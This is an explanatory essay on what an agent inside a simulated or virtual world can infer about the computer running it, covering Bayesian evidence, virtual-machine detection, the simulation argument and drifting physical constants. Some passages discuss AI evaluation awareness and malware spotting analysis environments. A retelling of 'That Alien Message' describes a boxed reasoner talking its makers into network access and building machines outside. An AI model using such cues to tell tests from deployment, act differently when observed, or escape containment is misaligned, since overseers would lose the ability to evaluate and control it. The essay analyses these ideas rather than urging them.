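# What an Embedded Agent Can Infer About Its Computational Substrate from Inside

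## What counts as evidence about the computer underneath

An embedded agent is a reasoner that is part of the world it observes and cannot see that world from outside. People are embedded agents, and so is a program that runs inside a computer-generated town. If a computer produces the agent's world, that computer and its method of computing are the agent's substrate, and the agent may wonder how much of the substrate it can detect from inside. Computer scientists faced a version of this question in the 1970s with virtual machines, which are computers imitated by software. Physicists later asked it about the whole universe through the simulation hypothesis, the claim that a computer produces our universe or our experience of it. By 2026 the question also mattered in practice to people who train and test AI systems in constructed environments, because some of those systems remark on faults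 in their surroundings.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the agent's position with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and acts on only through a controller, and he is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. Emmy is inside her world and made of the same stuff as everything around her. Because she is smaller than the world, she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. This is a problem for the standard account of learning, in which a reasoner starts with a set of complete possible worlds and rules out those that observation contradicts, because Emmy cannot store even one such world.

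Much of the formal theory of AI describes agents like Alexei, who are separate from their environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, a Cartesian dualist because it interacts with its environment as if from outside, and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. Emmy lacks this protection because whatever runs her world also runs her.

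An embedded agent might try to infer four things: whether a computer produces its world, what method the computer uses, who built the world and why, and what hardware runs it. Answering one need not answer another. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly separates three questions about physics: whether known techniques can simulate known physics, whether a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, and whether anyone is actually running our universe. He sees no nontrivial implication among them. He argues that our laws could be computable without anything outside computing them, just as spacetime can be curved without a larger flat space for it to curve in.

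### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write S for the hypothesis that a computer produces the agent's world, ¬S for its denial, and E for something the agent observes. Bayes' rule then reads:

P(S|E) / P(¬S|E) = P(S) / P(¬S) × P(E|S) / P(E|¬S)

The left side is the odds on S after the observation. The first fraction on the right is the odds before it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if S is true divided by its probability if S is false. An observation supports S only if this ratio is above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the odds stay the same, however strange the observation is.

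A high likelihood ratio can still leave a hypothesis improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of an American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000, whose probability of dying during the year was a little under 0.9%. About 57% of those who died were 75 or older, against 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore raises the probability of death substantially, but only to 8.2%.

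### The faithful-simulation limit

If every observation is exactly as probable in a simulation as in the same world with no computer underneath, then every likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1, and so is the product of any number of them. No experiment can then help decide between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes a difference in the probability of some outcome the condition for two hypotheses to differ in empirical content.

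An AI agent perceives its environment only through a stream of bits. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that a builder could in principle make this stream identical whether it comes from the real world or a simulated one. The agent might know all about the setup, including that such simulations are running, and still be unsure whether it is in one. The paper also asks whether this is possible in practice, since the agent would have to be advanced enough for a given task but simple enough for someone to put it in an indistinguishable simulation of that task.

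*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion about isolated simulations, which run without intervention once programmed. It holds that their inhabitants are equally right to treat their world as standalone, with no computer beneath it, and that calling the world a simulation adds something meaningful only when information from the outer world leaks in. One can reject this metaphysics and still accept that the inhabitants would need such a leak to have evidence of the computer.

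Even an unfaithful simulation may go undetected. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) argues that an efficient simulation of human history would have to approximate, so a simulated person's state of mind would in principle contain enough information to mark it as simulated. But the person could lack the computing power to extract that information. Emmy has the same limitation because she is small, so the ratio that matters to her is the one for observations she can make and process.

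That leaves two sources of evidence: departures from fidelity and background knowledge about who builds such worlds. A departure can be as crude as a major glitch in one's surroundings. *A Puzzle about Further Facts* (2018) reports that the philosopher Markosian held in 2014 that such a glitch would be evidence of being a brain in a vat. But to recognise a departure, the agent needs some idea of what a faithful world would be like. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), by the astronomer Kipping, notes that simulated people with no experience of the outer reality could not judge even a plainly unnatural event to be unphysical. They would presumably treat it as part of their physics. An AI system that has learned from records of the outside world is better placed, since it can compare its surroundings with those records.

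Background knowledge mostly enters through the prior odds, just as a doctor considers how common a disease is before testing for it. Bostrom's argument that simulated people may vastly outnumber unsimulated ones affects the prior odds. But background knowledge can also serve as an observation, as it does in Kipping's calculation. He compares the hypothesis that civilisations run simulations containing conscious beings with the hypothesis that none ever does. His observation is that humanity has not yet run such a simulation. This is certain if no civilisation ever does, but if some do, and each of those runs λ simulations, its probability approaches (λ − 1)/λ in a deep hierarchy of nested simulations. When λ is 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.999, so the observation is almost no evidence either way.

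Kipping puts the probability that we are simulated at just under 50%, given equal prior odds on the two hypotheses. That probability would rise sharply if humanity began to run such simulations, even without a glitch, because doing so would rule out the hypothesis that nobody does. The result depends heavily on the equal prior and on the assumption that counting simulated worlds is the right way to set one's expectations, which *Algorithmic idealism* denies.

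### One hypothesis, many methods

"Simulated" covers a great many arrangements. A computer might track every particle on a grid, or fill in details only where someone looks, or skip the world altogether and feed an observer suitable sensations. These leave different signs, or none. So the top half of the likelihood ratio is a weighted sum:

P(E|S) = w₁ × P(E|M₁) + w₂ × P(E|M₂) + …

Here M₁, M₂ and so on are the possible methods, and each weight w is the probability of the corresponding method given that the world is simulated. The weights add up to 1.

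Suppose, for illustration, that a sign has probability 0.005 if we are simulated and 0.001 if we are not. The likelihood ratio is 5, so seeing the sign raises a credence (a degree of belief) of 50% to odds of 5 to 1, or about 83%. If someone looks and doesn't see the sign, the ratio is 0.995 divided by 0.999, or about 0.996, which lowers the credence from 50% to about 49.9%. The result also depends on the starting credence, since someone who starts at 1% and sees the sign moves only to 4.8%.

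The 0.005 could arise, again with invented numbers, if 1% of the weight goes to a crude grid method that shows the sign with probability 0.4, and the other 99% goes to methods under which the sign is as rare as in an unsimulated world. The weighted sum is then very nearly 0.005. Seeing the sign raises the crude grid's share of the simulated possibilities from 1% to about 80%, while failing to see it cuts that share to about 0.6%. A failed search can therefore make one method much less probable while barely changing the probability of the general hypothesis. A successful search is stronger evidence about how the world is computed than about whether it is computed.

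After each failed search, believers in the simulation hypothesis can keep their belief by shifting weight to simulation methods that would leave no sign. Aaronson complains that most claimed consequences of the hypothesis are so hard to falsify that they resemble conspiracy theories. The fair procedure is to fix the weight given to each method before searching.

The denominator of the ratio, P(E|¬S), is even harder to estimate. ¬S includes every natural explanation of the sign, even those nobody has thought of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that likelihoods for such a leftover category can almost never be calculated. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) recounts that pulsars were first suspected to be the work of extraterrestrials, and that the discovery team held back the news until it had a physical mechanism. P(E|¬S) looks tiny until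 someone thinks of such a mechanism, and then the sign no longer counts as evidence for S.

### Three families of sign

The signs that people have proposed fall into three families, and video games have familiar examples of all of them.

Artefacts are features of a simulated world that come from the method of computing rather than the laws being simulated. In some old versions of *Minecraft*, a player who walks far enough from the starting point reaches a region of warped landscape, because a number in the terrain generator has grown too large for its allotted space. An inhabitant could learn something about how the program stores numbers by studying the region. Vidal and colleagues list rounding errors and the limits of a finite grid among the possible marks of a simulated universe. The best-known proposal is to look for a grid in the directions and energies of cosmic rays.

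Signs of saved effort are traces of work the simulator has avoided. Many games draw only objects within a set distance of the player, so a distant tree pops into view as the player approaches. The physical counterpart would be a world whose details are computed only when observed. However, a world that isn't computed at all might look the same, and Aaronson's complaint about proposals that treat quantum mechanics as a programming defect applies most strongly here.

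Traces of construction come from the builder's purposes, habits or haste. For example, a shopkeeper in an unfinished game may still have the placeholder name a designer typed in. Vidal and colleagues also include a message deliberately hidden in the constants of physics. These traces bear most directly on who built a world and why, and they can contribute to evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it.

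### Hardware and clocks

Of Emmy's four questions, the one about hardware is the least likely to be answerable. Tegmark (2017), in *Substrate-Independence*, notes that a conscious character in a computer game could not tell whether it ran on a desktop, a tablet or a phone, since universal computers can all perform the same computations. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, gives the formal reason, known as the compiler theorem. For any two universal machines, a fixed piece of code lets one run the other's programs with identical output. The inhabitants would therefore observe the same things on either machine, and the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. Real machines are finite and sometimes fail, so they may reveal a little more than the theorem allows. Even then, the warped land in *Minecraft* is evidence of a number format, which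 many kinds of chip can use.

An agent can't use a clock inside its world to measure the speed of the machine running it. Suppose the clock ticks once every 1,000 steps of computation and one of Emmy's thoughts takes 5,000 steps. She finds that the thought lasts five ticks. If each step takes time t in the outer world, the thought lasts 5,000t and a tick lasts 1,000t, so the ratio is five whatever the value of t. The simulator could halve the machine's speed, or switch it off for a century between two steps, and Emmy would still count five ticks. Schmidhuber likewise says that creatures in a computed universe have no idea how many instructions each step of their local time takes. The computer need not even work through the steps in order. *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) argues that it could simply store the whole four-dimensional history, and the world would feel just as real to its inhabitants.

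All this assumes that everything inside slows together. If part of what the agent observes keeps its own pace, the agent can detect the slowing. Gupta, Yocum and colleagues (2006) used this effect deliberately in *To Infinity and Beyond*. They slowed the passage of time for an operating system by a chosen factor, which made physical devices outside it, including the network, appear faster by the same factor to the programs running on it.

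In the early years of the online space game *EVE Online*, an overloaded server made tasks wait their turn, some far longer than others. *Introducing Time Dilation (TiDi)* (CCP Veritas, 2011), written on behalf of the game's developers, explains that destroying a ship required many exchanges with a database and could take many minutes. A reasoner inside the game could have noticed some processes falling behind others and suspected a shortage of computing power. The developers responded by slowing the game clock itself. They expected a battle of about 1,600 ships to run at 5% of normal speed while the attackers arrived and at about 30% once the fight was under way. *Time Dilation* (CCP Veritas, 2012) gives 18 January 2012 as the date the system went fully live. At its slowest setting, one second in the game takes ten seconds outside, according to the players' organisation EVE University.

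Players notice the slowdown because they have clocks outside the game. Their characters could have detected it only because the 2011 plan exempted certain long countdowns that players schedule their evenings around. A ship's shields would still recharge on the slowed clock, so a character who timed them against one of those countdowns during a large battle would have found them recharging up to ten times too slowly.

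## 1974 to 2008: Programs in virtual machines and reasoners in a box

A program in a virtual machine runs on a computer that engineers understand, whereas nobody knows whether our universe runs on a computer at all. In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg defined a virtual machine as an efficient, isolated duplicate of a real machine. They required the monitor, the software that creates the duplicate, to meet three conditions. The equivalence condition requires a program to behave exactly as it would without the monitor, apart from two permitted exceptions. The resource-control condition prevents a program from changing how much memory it has unless the monitor intervenes. The efficiency condition requires the hardware to execute all harmless instructions directly, which rules out ordinary simulators because they interpret every instruction in software and run far more slowly.

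Whether a computer can meet these conditions depends on its instructions. Processors of the time had a supervisor mode for the operating system and a more restricted user mode for everything else. Some instructions trapped in user mode, meaning the processor interrupted the program and handed control to supervisory software. Popek and Goldberg called an instruction privileged if it traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode. They called an instruction sensitive if it can change the mode or the amount of available memory, or if its result depends on the mode or on the program's location in real memory. They proved that one can build a monitor for any conventional computer of that generation whose sensitive instructions are all privileged.

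The proof works because the monitor runs everything else in user mode, even a guest operating system written to control the machine. When the guest tries a sensitive instruction, the processor traps, and the monitor supplies the result that the guest would have got on a machine of its own. If a sensitive instruction doesn't trap, its result reflects the real machine instead of the imitated one. The DEC PDP-10 had such an instruction, so it could not host a monitor of this kind. Designers paid little attention to the theorem for a long time. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a note from a university course on operating systems, calls it the most important finding in computer science to have been neglected in this way.

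### Why time and memory are exceptions

The two exceptions to equivalence are timing and available resources, because the monitor takes up time and resources. The monitor can need many ordinary instructions to imitate one trapped instruction, so parts of a program run more slowly than its author expected. It also occupies memory, so it may have to refuse a request that the full machine could meet.

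Popek and Goldberg accounted for the virtual machine's smaller memory by treating it as equivalent to a smaller real machine, so a program that runs short of memory can't tell which of the two it is on. They had no similar solution for time, so their formal definition leaves it out. The definition requires that if a real and a virtual machine start in matching states and the real one halts, the virtual one must halt in the matching state, however many steps it took. Their model also has no peripheral devices or interrupts, and so no timer or network connection that a program could use as a clock. Within those limits the equivalence is exact, and the likelihood ratio between the virtual machine and the smaller real one is 1 for anything the program can compute.

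A monitor is a program, so it can run inside another monitor if it doesn't depend on timing. This nesting can continue until the memory runs out. A program inside ten monitors would have less memory than a program inside one, but it could not count the layers, because a real machine with that little memory would look the same.

### Compatible but not transparent

By the 2000s, researchers often studied malicious software by running it inside virtual machines, and they worried that the software would detect the virtual machine and behave differently. Some hoped for a transparent virtual machine, one that even a program designed to detect it could not distinguish from real hardware. Engineers had already made virtual machines compatible, meaning that they ran the software people wanted at a good speed. Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) argued in *Compatibility Is Not Transparency* that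 a little more work would not remove the remaining differences from real hardware.

They grouped these differences into three kinds. Logical differences concern what the machine appears to be. A virtual machine might, for example, present modern processors on a motherboard from the 1990s, because imitating one old, simple design is easier than keeping up with new ones. Resource differences arise because the monitor shares memory and processor time with its guests. Timing differences include changes in how long one operation takes relative to another, so faster hardware doesn't remove them. Popek and Goldberg's exceptions cover resource and timing differences. Logical differences depart from equivalence, but builders tolerated them because they affected almost no software.

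A builder could try to hide all this by simulating the hardware exactly, down to each tick of the processor's clock, but Garfinkel and colleagues estimated that this would make the guest run about 25,000 times slower. One second of the guest's time would then take almost seven hours. Imitating the hardware's logic without its exact timing would still slow the guest about tenfold.

A completely sealed guest could no more notice the slowdown than Emmy could, but almost any message that arrives over a network can serve as an outside clock. The more work the monitor does to keep the guest's own clocks consistent with each other, the further they fall behind the outside world. Garfinkel and colleagues concluded that transparency was fundamentally infeasible as well as impractical. Their argument is strong for connected machines, but for a sealed machine they show only that exact imitation takes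 a lot of computing power and time, which would not stop a simulator that had enough of both.

They expected virtual machines to become common in business, so this conclusion did not alarm them. Malicious software that refused to run on virtual machines would then miss many of its targets. Suppose that 90% of the machines researchers use to study such software are virtual, compared with 5% of ordinary machines. Detecting a virtual machine then raises the odds that researchers are studying the program by a factor of 18. If 60% of ordinary machines become virtual, the factor falls to 1.5. The program can still detect its substrate just as well, but the result is much weaker evidence about why someone is running it.

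### That Alien Message

A program that looks for a virtual machine monitor already knows what real hardware is like. The short story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) instead imagines a reasoner with much greater ability and almost no information about the world outside its own. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, uses the humans in the story to represent an AI system that its makers have shut in a box. The makers appear as rather dim aliens.

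The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Starting one night, one star each second becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The timing is regular only as seen from Earth. People record the changes as a string of bits.

They work out the message's layout from its repetitions. The first 32 bits differ from the next 32 in only seven places, and patterns within these groups suggest that each contains four 8-bit numbers. After 16,384 bits the message begins to repeat approximately, which suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row. The stars stop flickering after about a month and a half, when the message is 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, long. The result resembles a picture, except that neighbours in a row are more alike than neighbours in a column.

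After years of study, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions differ in kind from the other two. The other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. The scientists know that a complicated enough theory can fit any data after the fact, so they show new students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the remaining 224.

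Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that it fits small movements in the five-dimensional space but doesn't fit any of the leading automaton theories. The third grid comes after another ten years, contains information about acceleration, and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as the scientists expect.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still favour Newton's theory. It might even think of general relativity from one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a summary of the story for a later rereading, more modestly describes a huge team of experts deducing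 principles on the order of Galilean gravity from one or two frames.

Over the following millennia, the humans notice creatures in the frames making signs with their tentacles, apparently to teach them the word "rock". They infer that the aliens are not very bright, and become reasonably certain that their own universe is a simulation running on a computer in the aliens' world. They decide not to probe it for bugs in case they shut themselves down. Eventually they persuade the aliens to give them network access and use it to build machines in the outer world. The events from the first conversation onwards take half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

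### How far a few million bits can go

Each additional bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Yudkowsky accepts this limit but argues that it allows far more inference than people assume. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that considers every computable hypothesis and updates on the data by Bayes' rule. A hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for each extra bit in the program needed to state it. Suppose that the laws of the senders' world fit into a program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. The first grid alone contains more than 500 times that many bits, so it could hold enough evidence to identify those laws.

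But the number of bits is only an upper limit on what can be learned from them. The humans could find the grid's layout only because the message was repetitive, and repeated bits add nothing new. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made a similar point in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023), the most detailed criticism of the story. With the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records hardly more information than a Game Boy camera. Even with the cap off, the twenty-first frame of a steadily accelerating apple adds little to the first twenty. In Yudkowsky's story, each new grid likewise adds little from the fourth onwards.

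To reproduce a webcam's frames, a program has to specify the physical laws and also the apple, the light, the camera and where it is pointing. These details may take far more bits than the laws. A reasoner that prefers short programs may therefore choose the wrong laws if they make the scene shorter to describe.

Even a short program can be very hard to find. There are about 10^240 possible strings of 100 bytes, far too many to try one by one. Solomonoff induction avoids this difficulty only by assuming unlimited computing power. An agent with limited computing power needs clues in the data that narrow the search.

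In 2022, a contributor to LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's story appeared, tried this out by posting a file of 2,095 numbers and asking for the short program behind it. Readers found the program within two days. The same contributor then set a harder puzzle in *Challenge* (2022), using a program of similar length that did only integer arithmetic and simple logic. He said he would be shocked if anyone solved it, and that he partly wanted to show how hard it is for people to recover even fairly simple programs from their output. He thought the first puzzle had been too easy because each number depended in a simple way on two earlier ones and the file used a standard number format. The difficulty therefore depended much more on how visible the program's workings were in the output than on the program's length.

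There has also been progress on the first step in the story, finding the layout. Hutson (2023), in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, reports on a method that could recover the number and size of a message's dimensions from its bits. Working out what a message means can take much longer. For the art project *A Sign in Space*, Daniela de Paulis and her collaborators composed a mock alien message, and Scientific American describes her struggle to remove human and regional habits of thought from it. A European spacecraft transmitted it from Mars in May 2023. According to a European Space Agency report carried by Slashdot, some 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio signal in ten days, but it took about a year before a father and daughter deciphered it as a picture of five amino acids. They already knew what amino acids were, whereas the humans in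 Yudkowsky's story could not have known the senders' chemistry. But they were also working in their spare time, so the year they took does not show how long a much faster reasoner would need.

### Many laws for one apple

Suppose the reasoner has decoded the frames and can see two apples falling. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but the apples fall side by side without visibly approaching. titotal calculates that two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. He estimates that the attraction would move them about the width of an atom in ten seconds. That is too low, apparently because he did not divide the force by the apple's mass, but the correct distance is still only about a billionth of a metre, which is too small for any webcam to record.

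Many other explanations fit the same frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture, which would seem extravagant to a reasoner that has never heard of planets. The evidence that eventually favoured general relativity over Newton came from the orbit of Mercury and from starlight bending by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it passed the Sun, neither of which appears in a picture of an apple.

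Physicists usually separate such theories by experiment. Henry Cavendish, for example, measured the attraction between two objects in the laboratory with a heavy ball and a delicate balance, enclosed to keep out the wind. A reader commenting on *That Alien Message* objected that one needs to drop a rock and compare it with a rock that nobody dropped. The humans in the story can't run such experiments on the aliens' world, and their knowledge of its physics is still incomplete when they get access to the aliens' research papers.

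Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that he said only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, not that it would believe it. titotal reads him as claiming that the superintelligence would give the theory a fairly high probability, and aims most of his objections at that stronger claim. Defenders also argue that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory for someone fluent in the mathematics, in which case a few frames would give little reason to prefer either. This is a reasonable defence of the weaker claim, but a reasoner can't yet do much with the right theory if it is only one of a very long list of candidates.

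In a comment on Writer's 2024 post of an animated version of the story, titotal added that the story's humans have a whole universe in which to compute and run experiments, while an AI system has only the resources people give it. The humans also have ten years to analyse each frame, and they can apply the science they developed by studying their own rich world.

### The laws of a world and the computer beneath it

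In his post, titotal asks readers how a superintelligence might derive general relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures and right about ours only by luck.

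Titotal argues that a reasoner who might be in a simulation should therefore expect crude laws that need little computation, since nobody would program general relativity just to show an apple falling. A defender can object that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. Solomonoff induction favours laws that are short to write down, however long they take to compute, while a simulator with limited computing power favours laws that are quick to compute. Einstein's equations are short but take a lot of work to solve. The reasoner can't tell which standard applies, because it doesn't know whether someone has to supply the computation. Both standards concern the laws of the world in the pictures, though, and the reasoner could get those laws completely right without learning anything about the computer that produced the pictures.

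The humans in Yudkowsky's story conclude that they live in a simulation from clues other than the physics of their own world. They have seen stars flicker in a pattern visible only from Earth, and they have found that the physics of another world seems to allow far more powerful computers than theirs. Every attempt to build a powerful AI also melts the hardware, although Yudkowsky says he added this only to keep human beings in the story. If the stars had never changed, seventy years of watching apples would have taught these people how apples fall in their universe but nothing about what runs it. The story illustrates well how much a clever reasoner could do with information leaked from outside, but it gives no reason to think that the reasoner could do as much without that information.

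Data can also carry traces of the device that recorded them. Another reader of *That Alien Message* suggested that a video of a falling rock would reveal something about the camera through lens flare, and something about human eyes through its three colour channels. These clues to how someone made the video would be there even if the rock obeyed invented laws. They may be more useful to a reasoner in a box than the rock's motion, and they resemble the cues that AI agents now notice in test environments.

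The builders of virtual machines tolerated oddities in the virtual hardware because customers' programs ran well on it, and the animator of titotal's apple left out gravity because the apple looked right without it. In both cases, making something good enough for its intended use took far less work than making it indistinguishable from the real thing. A program or viewer could still find the shortcuts by examining things the intended users had no reason to check.

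## 2001 to 2008: The simulation argument and the first proposed signs

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, after circulating a draft for a couple of years. To reason about whether a computer runs our world, he started with the world as science describes it and considered what a civilisation with far better computers than ours might do with them. His argument doesn't require looking for shortcuts in the computation.

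Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once it has the technology to run ancestor simulations, which recreate the civilisation's own history, or variations on it, in enough detail for the people inside to be conscious. He assumes that a computer could produce consciousness. He argues that at least one of three propositions is true: the human species is very likely to die out before it becomes posthuman, posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many ancestor simulations, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

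One can accept the simulation argument and still doubt that we live in a simulation. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a number. He remarks that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which of its propositions is true but disagree about which one, so many of them must be overconfident.

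### From a fraction to a credence

Suppose that each civilisation has H people before it either dies out or becomes posthuman. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, q the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of these runs. If each simulation also contains H people, there are p × q × N simulated people for every unsimulated one. The simulated fraction of everyone with experiences like ours is therefore:

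f = pqN / (pqN + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those runs simulations, and each of these runs a million, then pqN is 100 and f is about 99%. With the same N, f falls below 1% only if fewer than about one civilisation in 100 million runs simulations. Bostrom expected N to be enormous. He estimated in 2003 that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the mental history of all humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

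H cancels out of the formula only if civilisations that run simulations had roughly as many people in their early history as those that don't. If the civilisations that don't run simulations had vastly larger early populations, most people could be unsimulated even if the others ran many simulations. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a fix in 2011, one version of which assumes that the difference in population is not astronomically large. An infinite world may also contain infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, which would leave the fraction who are simulated undefined. For that case, Bostrom suggests counting the people within a sphere around the outermost computer and finding the value the fraction approaches as the sphere grows.

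Bostrom uses an indifference principle to get from the formula, which describes a population, to what an embedded agent should believe about itself. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence that you live in a simulation should be x. He compares this to knowing what percentage of people carry a genetic sequence that has no noticeable effects. Until you have your DNA tested, your credence that you carry the sequence should equal that percentage.

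Bostrom also answers the objection that we may be an early generation, with all the simulated people still to come. He replies that nobody can tell which generation they belong to, and that if everybody guessed they came very early, almost everybody would be wrong.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson examined four readings of the indifference principle in 2003 and concluded that none of them supports the argument. If a person who sees a real tree has better evidence than a simulated person who only seems to see one, the principle need not apply to them. But neither person can tell from the experience which kind of evidence they have, so this objection helps little with the practical question of what Emmy, the agent inside her world, should expect.

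Bostrom's argument draws on background knowledge about the physical limits of computing and what civilisations may do, and does not require an artefact. It sets the prior odds that Emmy then updates with Bayes' rule. Other background knowledge can change these odds. If humanity came close to technological maturity with no great danger in sight, early extinction would look less likely and the other two propositions more likely. Evidence of a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilisation would have the opposite effect. Bostrom also suggests that an extraordinarily prominent person may have an additional reason to suspect a simulation, since simulators might model a few important figures in full and use crude stand-ins for everyone else. He admits that such reasoning is murky.

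### Can simulated people trust their computer science?

We estimate what computers can do by observing our own world. If that world is simulated, its physics may differ from the physics of the world that contains the computer, and we seem to lose our reason for thinking that anyone there could run large numbers of simulations. The simulation argument would then undermine itself. Bostrom credits F. Besnard with a version of this objection from 2004 and says that others have raised it since.

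Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, the outer world permits simulations and contains at least one, and the proposition that we live in a simulation is true. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computing at face value, and the original reasoning applies. Either way, at least one of the three propositions is true.

This works if the third proposition means only that we live in a simulation. Bostrom's formal version is the stronger claim that nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in one, which does not follow from our living in one. The outer world might have weak computers and only a handful of simulations, including ours. Even so, the reply defeats the objection that the argument undermines its own premises. But a simulated agent would learn little about its substrate this way. Emmy would learn that some outer computer exists and can run her world, but not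 what it is made of or how it computes.

### Barrow's flawed simulators

In *Living in a Simulated Universe*, the Cambridge cosmologist John Barrow took up Bostrom's conclusion and asked what scientists inside a simulation might observe. He expected simulators to save work by using plausible rules of thumb. He compared the simulators to Disney's animators, who draw light reflecting from a lake without calculating it from quantum theory. The result looks realistic if nobody examines it too closely.

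Even simulators who tried to compute everything properly would probably have an incomplete or slightly mistaken knowledge of the laws of nature. Barrow thought the resulting flaws would be subtle but would build up over long periods and eventually stop the simulation from working unless its creators patched it. The inhabitants would then occasionally see the laws appear to break down, and their astronomers might find the constants of nature slowly changing. He also expected simulators to use error-correcting codes, which detect and repair mistakes in stored information. Each repair might look from inside like a sudden violation of known physics. He repeated these predictions in *The infinite book* (2005).

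Barrow is too quick to infer visible trouble from mistaken laws. A computer can follow a mistaken law as consistently as a correct one, and the inhabitants, as Kipping noted, would take it for physics. Trouble arises only if the rules conflict, rounding errors accumulate, or the simulators change a law partway through. Error-correcting codes also don't usually produce sudden changes that a program can notice. In ordinary computer memory, the hardware corrects a wrong bit before the program reads it. Barrow's signs are therefore most likely to come from simulators who can keep a universe running but repair it late or clumsily.

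### Have the constants drifted?

Barrow had in mind a measurement of the fine-structure constant, written α and equal to about 1/137, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. In 2001 he had co-authored a study of light from quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. Gas clouds absorb some of this light on its way to Earth, and the wavelengths they absorb depend on the value of α at that time and place. He and his colleagues reported signs that α had changed.

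Later work pointed to differences in α of a few parts per million, and by 2011 to α being larger in one direction of the sky and smaller in the opposite direction. Muller, Beelen and colleagues (2025) report in *A sub-ppm upper limit on the cosmological variations* that systematic errors now seem the most likely explanation. For example, the instruments that spread light into its wavelengths introduce distortions that are hard to calibrate.

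Muller and colleagues made their own test with radio waves from a quasar, which passed through a galaxy when the universe was about half its present age. Water and methylidyne molecules in the galaxy absorbed some of the waves. A change in α would shift the methylidyne lines relative to the water lines, as if the two gases were moving at different speeds. A change of five parts per million would produce an apparent difference of 2.4 kilometres per second. The measured difference was 0.05 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 0.03. After allowing for a possible change in particle masses, they concluded that α differed by less than 0.55 parts per million. They also compared this galaxy with one on almost the opposite side of the sky. The 2011 pattern implied a difference in α of about 13 parts per million between the two, but they found less than 1.6.

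Atomic clocks can test whether α is drifting now. Lide, Hardin and Sanner (2026), in *Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts*, measured the ratio of two light frequencies in a single ytterbium ion, which would change if α did. Together with earlier German measurements, their result gives a drift of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ per year with an uncertainty of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is consistent with no drift. A steady change of five parts per million over ten billion years would mean a yearly drift nearly 2,000 times that uncertainty.

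A result for another constant, the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, remains unexplained. In *Indications of electron-to-proton mass ratio variations in the Galaxy*, Vorotyntseva and Levshakov (2026) examined methanol's spectral lines in a gas cloud near the centre of our galaxy and found a ratio about 3.4 parts in ten million below the laboratory value, a difference more than eight times their stated uncertainty. The same lines in a cloud in Orion, far from the centre, showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that dark matter may affect the electron's mass.

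A simpler explanation may be that a weak line from another molecule is hidden in the edge of a methanol line. The reported difference corresponds to a shift of less than 0.2 kilometres per second in lines about 14 kilometres per second wide, so even a weak line might produce it. In *Constraints on μ-variations from the methanol CH3OH thermal lines in the Galaxy*, the same two researchers and a colleague (Shtein, Vorotyntseva and Levshakov, 2026) found no significant change across seven clouds between about 5,000 and 42,000 light years from the centre. They also warn that hidden overlaps can move a line's apparent centre without visibly altering its shape.

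These limits make large or rapid drifts implausible, but they are only weak evidence against Barrow's hypothesis because he never said how large or fast the drift should be. A confirmed drift would not be strong evidence for a simulation either, because P(E|¬S), the probability of the observation in an unsimulated world, is too high. Paul Dirac suggested in 1937 that the constants might vary, and several theories with extra dimensions or new fields predict that they do, so physicists could explain a drift without a simulation.

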